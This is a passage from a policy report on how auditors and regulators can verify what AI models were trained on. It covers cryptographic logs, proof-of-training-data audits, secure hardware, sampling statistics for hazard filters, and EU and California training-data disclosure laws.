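Hashes also let a developer commit to a corpus without publishing it. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses a Merkle tree, in which software hashes each document, then hashes the results together in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. The developer publishes that final hash in a log that allows additions but no changes. Altering any document would change the final hash. To prove later that one document was among 10 billion, the developer needs to show only about 34 hashes, roughly a kilobyte.

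Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) built a working system of this kind at Intel, described in *Atlas*. Each signed entry includes the hashes of the entries for its inputs, so a reviewer can trace a model back to its raw data. In their tests, record-keeping added less than 8% to the time needed to fine-tune BERT (a small language model) and a model that ranks search results.

Such a record makes some human review practical again. NVIDIA produced 2.1 trillion tokens with five rewriting prompts, few enough for an expert to read. If someone later finds a hazardous page, reviewers can also use the record to find every rewritten copy. But they can't trace what the teacher model was trained on unless its developer kept a record too.

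A signature shows who made a log entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry was correct. A developer could leave a batch of files out of the log, carelessly or on purpose, so an auditor needs some way to check the record against the model.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check what a model was trained on. One proposed use is catching a developer who falsely claims, based on the training data, that a model lacks an ability. The developer gives an auditor the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

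1. Before training, the developer hashes every example and combines the hashes with a short random number to make a seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one example would change the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that leads to the same model.
2. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint after each segment of the data.
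3. The auditor recomputes the hashes and the seed, and checks the starting weights and the order.
4. For each segment, the auditor measures the model's loss on about 1% of the examples, using the checkpoints before and after it. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. If this effect is missing, the model probably didn't train on that segment.
5. The auditor looks for sudden jumps in the weights, or in the loss on text kept out of training, and marks the segments where they occur.
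6. The auditor retrains the marked segments and a few random ones, then compares the results with the saved checkpoints. Small differences are normal because the hardware doesn't repeat calculations exactly.

Measuring the losses takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The main experiment split the training of a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 into 18 segments, so retraining two of them would add about 11%. The auditor also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's confidential data and weights.

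The method is good at detecting data that the developer listed but didn't use. Detecting unlisted data is harder, because the auditor can't measure the loss on documents that nobody has disclosed. Only retraining can confirm that extra data was used. In one test, retraining detected a segment to which the researchers had added 5% more data from GitHub, or about 25 million tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could escape detection. If the unrecorded trade magazines in the safe example all fell into one of 1,000 segments and caused no visible jump, an auditor who retrained ten random segments would have a 1% chance of picking the right one.

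The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist until the model produces it. This is a serious gap for claims about hacking, because Moonshot traced part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to its reinforcement learning tasks.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Newer systems are designed to check training without giving the auditor the data or weights. Many rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The hardware can sign a measurement of the software it has loaded, so an outsider can verify what is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calls this attestation.

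In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use secure hardware only for the audit. Training runs on ordinary chips while software saves intermediate results and sends their hashes to the client. Afterwards, the client picks random blocks of the calculation, and the secure hardware repeats them. Full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model took 11% to 28% longer and produced at least 179 gigabytes of stored results for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would need about 87 terabytes.

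Random audits, like retraining, are least likely to detect small omissions. If an audit checks a random fraction π of the blocks and k blocks are false, the chance of finding at least one false block is about 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ. Checking 10% of blocks finds at least one of 22 false blocks about 90% of the time, but finds a single false block only 10% of the time.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the whole job in secure hardware and hashes each record as the program reads it, so nobody can swap a file between the check and its use. The system can also attest that a particular program turned one dataset into another, so an outsider could confirm that the declared filter ran on the declared files, but not that the filter caught the hazardous ones. Hashing took about 2.5 milliseconds per record. At that rate, 10 billion documents would take 290 days on one processor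 core, or seven hours on a thousand.

Training GPT-2 this way on a single secure GPU took 425 minutes instead of 401. When training uses several GPUs, they have to encrypt everything they send one another, which adds more time. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that training on four secure GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. Sending data in bigger batches reduced the slowdown for that model to about three times. The slowdown grows with the number of GPUs, and developers train frontier models on many thousands. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) avoids much of it by leaving the heavy computation to ordinary GPUs and having a small secure core recompute random samples.

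Secure hardware also has to be protected from physical attack, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that users have to trust the cloud company to do this. When a developer trains in its own data centre, the company being audited is also the one protecting the machines.

Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in any chip. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proving one training step on one example took two to four minutes, plus several more to commit to the values involved. Verifying the proof took less than four seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) says that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running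 it. If the same ratio held for pretraining, a proof for one of the *Deep Ignorance* models, which cost about $90,000 to pretrain, would cost about $90 million.

| Method | Largest language model tested | Added time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loss tests and retraining (Choi and colleagues) | 124 million parameters, pretrained | 1.3%, plus retraining |
| Random blocks repeated in secure hardware (Jin and colleagues) | 14 billion, fine-tuned | 11% to 28%, plus the audit |
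| One secure GPU (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | 124 million, pretrained | About 6%, plus the cost of secure mode |
| One secure GPU (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | 8 billion, LoRA | About 1.4%, plus the cost of secure mode |
| Four secure GPUs (Lee and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | About 3 times as long, after tuning |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion, LoRA | About 1,000 times as long |

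Choi and colleagues also saw the loss effect in models of up to a billion parameters. None of these experiments comes close to verifying the pretraining of a frontier model, though verifying fine-tuning on a modest dataset is feasible.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) judge that proving full training takes too much computation for language models. Their method instead has the developer commit to the finished weights, then prove the model's loss on text the auditor chooses after that commitment. For a 13-billion-parameter model this took 131 seconds, counting only the operations their prototype covers. The proof gives no information about the training data, but it could let an auditor confirm that a secret model predicts hazardous text badly, as long as the auditor is willing to show the developer that text.

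Some training may also never have been logged. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that verified reports on nearly all the significant work in a data centre could rule out a large hidden run, but a small one would be easy to miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run declared at 10²⁵ operations might actually use 1.5 times as many. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about one eighteen-hundredth of the computation of pretraining, far less than that discrepancy.

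### What a clean sample shows

Now suppose the record is completely accurate and lists 10 billion documents that passed the filter. An auditor reads 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds nothing hazardous. If a fraction p of the documents is hazardous, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is one in 1,000 and n is 3,000. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the hazardous fraction is below about one in 1,000, which still allows up to 10 million hazardous documents. In general, when a sample of n contains no hazardous documents, the 95% upper limit on the hazardous fraction is about 3/n.

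| Clean documents read | Upper limit on the rate | Hazardous documents still possible | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 100 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 5 working years |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10,000 | 50 working years |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 100 | 5,000 working years |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be far lower. But an auditor should expect a clean sample even if the corpus contains thousands of hazardous documents. If it contained 10,000, a sample of 3,000 documents would have only a 0.3% chance of including at least one.

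The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every hazard. If the reader notices only 80% of them, each limit rises by a quarter. Even a very large sample won't reveal a kind of hazard that the reader never notices. AI models could read three million documents quickly, but the audit would then depend on the same sort of judgement as the filter.

An accurate record improves the audit. The developer can publish a hash of the whole corpus before the auditor draws the sample, and so can't clean up the chosen documents afterwards. The auditor can also use the sampling weights to draw documents in proportion to how often the model trained on them. Otherwise a page used seven times in training would count the same as one used once.

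### Searching where hazards are likely

An auditor can get a much lower upper limit on the number of hazardous documents by sampling where they are most likely to be. Suppose a classifier picks out the 1% of retained documents closest to dangerous biology, which is 100 million documents. If a random sample of 3,000 from that group contains no hazardous documents, the upper limit for the group is about 100,000. If the group also contains at least 90% of all the hazardous documents, the limit for the whole corpus is about 111,000, compared with 10 million from an even sample of the same size.

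The improvement depends entirely on the 90% figure, which the sample doesn't test. Testing it would require sampling the other 9.9 billion documents, which brings back the original problem. Targeted search works best for hazards that experts can already describe.

### Planting test documents

Auditors can test the filter directly by adding known hazardous documents to the raw data and counting how many get through. The idea is old in computing. Jin and colleagues cite volunteer computing projects that mixed in tasks with known answers to catch bad results.

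If the filter removes all 300 planted documents, its miss rate for documents of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If experts also estimate, from a sample of the removed documents, that 100,000 of them were hazardous, a 1% miss rate would leave about 1,000 hazardous documents in the corpus. The experts' sample can be small because hazardous documents are common among those removed. Reading 3,000 retained documents at random could not support so low a figure.

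This assumes that the planted documents are as hard to detect as the real ones. AI-written examples may be much easier to detect, as Anthropic's filtering experiment suggested. Real documents that experts have kept from the filter's builders are better, and they should include awkward cases, such as the Portuguese forum thread in the safe example. The builders must not know which documents the auditor planted, or they could tune the filter to catch them. Before training begins, the auditor has to use the record to find and delete every planted document that got through the filter, along with any rewritten versions.

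### Comparing independent filters

Auditors can estimate how many hazardous documents two filters both missed by comparing what each one caught. Suppose one filter catches 900 hazardous documents, another catches 800, and 720 appear on both lists. The first filter has caught 90% of the documents the second one found. If it catches the same share of all hazardous documents, there are 1,000 of them (900 divided by 0.9). Together the filters found 980, so both would have missed about 20. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

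The estimate requires the filters to make their mistakes independently and people to confirm that the documents on both lists are hazardous. If another 500 documents describe pathogens by outdated names that neither filter recognises, the lists don't change, so the estimate stays at 20 although the true number is 520. Filters trained on labels from the same AI model are likely to share such gaps. Planted documents with outdated names would expose this gap, but only if somebody thought to include them.

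### Where people can still read everything

Some later training stages are small enough for full human review. One person spending two minutes on each could read 10,000 fine-tuning examples in about two months. People can't read all of the 100 million attempts a model may make in reinforcement learning, but they can read many of the task descriptions and the rules for rewards. Such a review would catch an exercise in writing exploits, but probably not a trait spread thinly across thousands of ordinary-looking answers, like the traits that survived filtering in Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini.

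## What training-data disclosure laws can certify

The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013, both in force in December 2026, require developers to disclose some information about their training data. Legislators wrote both laws mainly for copyright holders, people whose personal data developers collect, and consumers. Neither law requires a developer to tell the public whether it removed material on weapons or hacking, so a developer could comply fully with both and still provide little support for an argument that its model lacks a dangerous capability.

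### The EU's public summary

Under the AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market has to publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if its weights are open. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The summary has to cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, but it doesn't have to cover documents that the finished model looks up while answering.

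The Commission's main aim is to help rightsholders find out whether developers used their work. It also hopes to support data protection, research and competition. The closest reference to safety in the notice is a remark that researchers could examine the "potential risks and harms associated with the data used".

The required detail depends on where the data came from. A developer must name and link any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text. Smaller public datasets need only a general description. For data licensed from rightsholders, the developer states only that it has licences and whether they cover text, images or something else. For pages it scraped itself, the developer describes the crawler, the dates and the kinds of site, and lists the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains,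 whichever is fewer.

These thresholds may suit a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer scraped its site, but they are far too coarse for tracing hazardous content. A developer that used ten trillion tokens of public datasets could leave any dataset under 300 billion tokens unnamed. That is about 1,000 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. A developer that scraped 20 million domains would list two million of them, and a small Portuguese forum with a thread about the safe would probably be among the other 18 million.

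The summary also does not state the data mixture. The developer only ticks one of three boxes for the total amount of text, and the middle box runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. Raising science text from 10% to 30% of the mixture, as in the earlier example, would not change the summary.

For synthetic data, the developer names the models that wrote it and links to their summaries, if those models are on the market. For other teacher models, including its own unreleased ones, it describes what it knows about their training data in general terms. This could help with premise 1, that the record of the corpus is complete, because a reader could trace a student model to its teacher and on to the teacher's teacher. But the rule excludes AI models that "clean or enrich" data, so a developer doesn't have to name the classifier that decided which pages to keep, even though sceptics have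 most reason to doubt that step. The rule is also unclear about web pages that a model has rewritten, since a developer could describe the rewriting as cleaning. For Arcee's Trinity Large, that choice would affect about 6.5 trillion tokens.

The form's section on filtering covers only content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. Much of what a weapons filter has to remove is legal, including virology papers and write-ups of software flaws. The form has an optional box where the developer can mention such a filter.

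### The file for regulators

The Act also requires a technical file, which the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, can request. Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the list of contents. The file must describe the type and provenance of the data, how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it, the number of data points, and any measures for detecting unsuitable sources. For models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, the file must also include detailed test results and an account of any adversarial testing.

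This is much closer to what a reviewer of an inability argument needs. But the annex requires a description of the filter, not a measurement of what it missed, so a developer may have no recall figure to provide.

Developers of open-weight models may also be exempt from this duty. The Act requires no technical file for free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. As adopted, it presumed such risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Figures from Reflection imply that pretraining Beam took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (six for each of 23.4 billion active parameters, times 23.8 trillion tokens). Post-training added an amount that the company hasn't published, and the Commission can also place a smaller model in the systemic-risk category. But a capable open-weight model could plausibly stay below the threshold and require only the public summary. This exemption is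 unfortunate because filtering matters most for open-weight models.

### Dates, penalties and the 2026 amendments

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

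The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models continue to apply, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide to the changes. The amendments also allow daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a breach continues. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they put the AI Office in sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and clarify the office's powers to request information and carry out remote and on-site inspections.

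An older rule in the Commission's notice allows the summary for a new version of a model to cover only the data used to modify the original model, with a link to the original's summary. A summary for Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore describe the later training from which Moonshot removed security material, and leave pretraining to the summary for K3. A reader who didn't follow the link would learn nothing about the pretraining data, from which the model may have learned much of what it knows about hacking.

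### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems released to Californians in or after 2022. According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the law is meant to let consumers compare systems and judge how much to trust them. Developers have to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets before each release or substantial modification.

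The current text, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve items. Five describe the datasets: their sources or owners, their purpose, the number of data points, the types of data, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Three concern legal protection: whether the data includes intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information. Two are the dates when the developer collected the data and first used it. The last two, which bear most directly on safety, are whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

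The statute counts fine-tuning as training, so a developer can't limit its summary to pretraining. But a developer could answer the question about data cleaning by saying that it removed spam to improve quality. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup adds that legislators first considered requiring a description of each dataset. They chose the looser standard partly because a developer's selection of datasets might itself be a trade secret.

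The law may not survive in its present form. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. The judge criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, in an order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), so developers still have to publish their disclosures. The appeal concerns only whether to block enforcement during the case, so the constitutional questions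 will remain open whoever wins it.

### Matching the rules to the premises

The table compares the disclosures the two laws require with the information an inability argument needs. It covers three premises: the record of the corpus is complete (1), the filter removed the hazardous content (2), and no later training stage supplied the capability (4).

| Information needed | Premise | EU public summary | EU file for regulators | California summary |
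|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 1 | Large public datasets, top 10% of scraped domains | Type and provenance of data | Sources or owners, at a high level |
| Filtering steps | 2 | Measures against illegal content | Cleaning and filtering methods | Whether and why the developer modified the data |
| Hazardous categories and miss rate | 2 | Not required | Not listed | Not required |
| Proportions | 2 | Three size bands | Number of data points and main characteristics | Number of data points, in ranges |
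| Synthetic data | 1 and 4 | Names of teacher models | No separate item | Whether the developer used any |
| Later training stages | 4 | Covered | Training methods, and fine-tuning for systemic-risk models | Fine-tuning covered |

None of these items supports premise 3, that the capability depends on the removed content. The only items that might bear on premise 5, that the ignorance lasts in use, are the test results in the file for systemic-risk models.

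The coverage of premise 4 has a gap for reinforcement learning. The EU template covers AI feedback and data that people produce for reinforcement learning, but it has no clear place for exercises that a program marks. A developer could describe security exercises like the ones Moonshot found in its own training as "software tasks" without revealing that they involved security.

A regulator with access to the developer's systems could verify many of the disclosed items. It could recompute the list of domains from the stored web addresses, look up the teacher models in the logs of generated text, and compare the stated amounts with the training settings. It could also rerun the filter on a sample of files. Verifying that the list is complete is harder and would require something like signed logs or proof of training data.

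Under the Commission's notice, however, the AI Office checks whether the developer has filled in the public summary template correctly, but not whether it trained on any specific content. California's law has no inspection procedure. Popular AI expects the state to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices. Officials could then act against a missing or inadequate summary, but they wouldn't see the corpus.

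### Three published accounts

OpenAI's California disclosure, as Popular AI describes it, groups the data for all the company's systems by broad source: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. At that level of detail, a reader can't distinguish gpt-oss-120b, whose pretraining data OpenAI filtered to remove hazardous biology, from a model without that filter. xAI's disclosure also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material.

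Reflection's voluntary November 2026 report on Beam is more than 150 pages long, and only one paragraph of about 100 words covers safety filtering of the pretraining data. That paragraph mentions no filter for weapons or hacking, but the introduction to the same part of the report describes "pretraining data filtering for harmful content". Someone who read only that phrase could easily assume that the filter covered weapons.

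The paragraph gives no figures for how much text the filters removed or how often they made mistakes. Reflection does give figures for other parts of its safety work. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the fine-tuning data for the teacher model that specialised in safety, and safety tasks had a fixed 5% weight in that teacher's reinforcement learning. For the fine-tuning examples, one model wrote several candidate answers, an AI judge discarded those that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, and another model rewrote the rest. These details are useful for premise 4, though they concern how Beam learned to refuse rather than what it knows.

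The paragraph on filtering would probably satisfy California's item on cleaning, because in it the company states that it modified the data and explains why. An account of filtering can therefore be legally adequate without mentioning hazardous knowledge.

### Publishing more

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that supports disclosure, argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that the companies building these systems shouldn't also decide what the public learns about them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also supports disclosure. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label.

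Comparing disclosure to an ingredient list works well for copyright and privacy, where people want to know what went into a model. An inability argument is more like a claim that a food contains no nuts. Listing flour, sugar and butter doesn't establish that, because nuts could have got in by contamination, which the manufacturer has to test for. Better disclosure for safety would therefore add evidence about what the filter missed, as well as a longer list of sources.

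Developers mainly object that their choice of data is valuable. In its first motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI said the law "hands competitors a roadmap". It later argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. This is plausible, since developers spend heavily on finding good data and testing mixtures of it. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

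Trade secrecy is a much better reason for hiding the data mixture than for hiding a filter's miss rate. A rival would gain little from learning that a bioweapons filter missed 2% of a test set. A developer that bases a safety argument on its training data can't reasonably expect others to accept that argument while keeping all the evidence secret.

A more serious objection is that disclosure could help attackers. If a filtered model is expensive to retrain because the relevant data is scarce, a list of removed sources would show an attacker where to look. Even a list of permitted sources could help an attacker, who could compare it with a public web crawl to see which large sites were missing. Many sites would be missing for other reasons, though, such as a publisher's refusal to allow AI training.

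But a developer can describe a filter in some detail without publishing such a guide. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, published their removal rates and test results but withheld the sensitive details. Broad categories, removal rates and miss rates help a reviewer far more than an attacker. The exact thresholds, the removed pages and examples of what got through are more useful to an attacker and should stay private.

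### Showing a regulator instead

Confidential disclosure would let a regulator examine the private material. EU law already partly provides for this, because the technical file covers provenance and filtering and the AI Office can demand information. The Act also allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading answers, so developers have a reason to be careful even about statements that are hard to check.

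A developer making an inability argument could give the regulator the full list of sources, the version of the filter used at each stage, the final mixture, the names of the teacher models and the reinforcement learning tasks. The regulator could then measure how often the saved filter misses hazardous documents that the developer has never seen. Inspectors could do this work on the developer's premises, so that there is no second copy of the most dangerous material to steal.

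The regulator would need experts in biology and computer security as well as data engineers, and the public would have to trust their judgement. It would also have to word its findings narrowly. For example, it could certify that a named filter ran on all the listed pretraining and mid-training data and missed three of 300 test documents. Those facts would not establish that the model is unable to help with a weapon, so the regulator would have to test the model itself before certifying that.

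The timing of disclosure is also a problem. The public summary is due when a model goes on the market, and the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before then (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). California requires publication before release but doesn't say how long before. If a regulator finds a false statement about how a closed model's data was filtered, it can still have the developer restrict access. But it may first see the statement for an open-weight model on the day that anyone can download the weights, and correcting the summary doesn't remove the copies people already have. A developer that wants a regulator to vouch for its filter would have to submit the evidence well before releasing the weights, which neither law requires.
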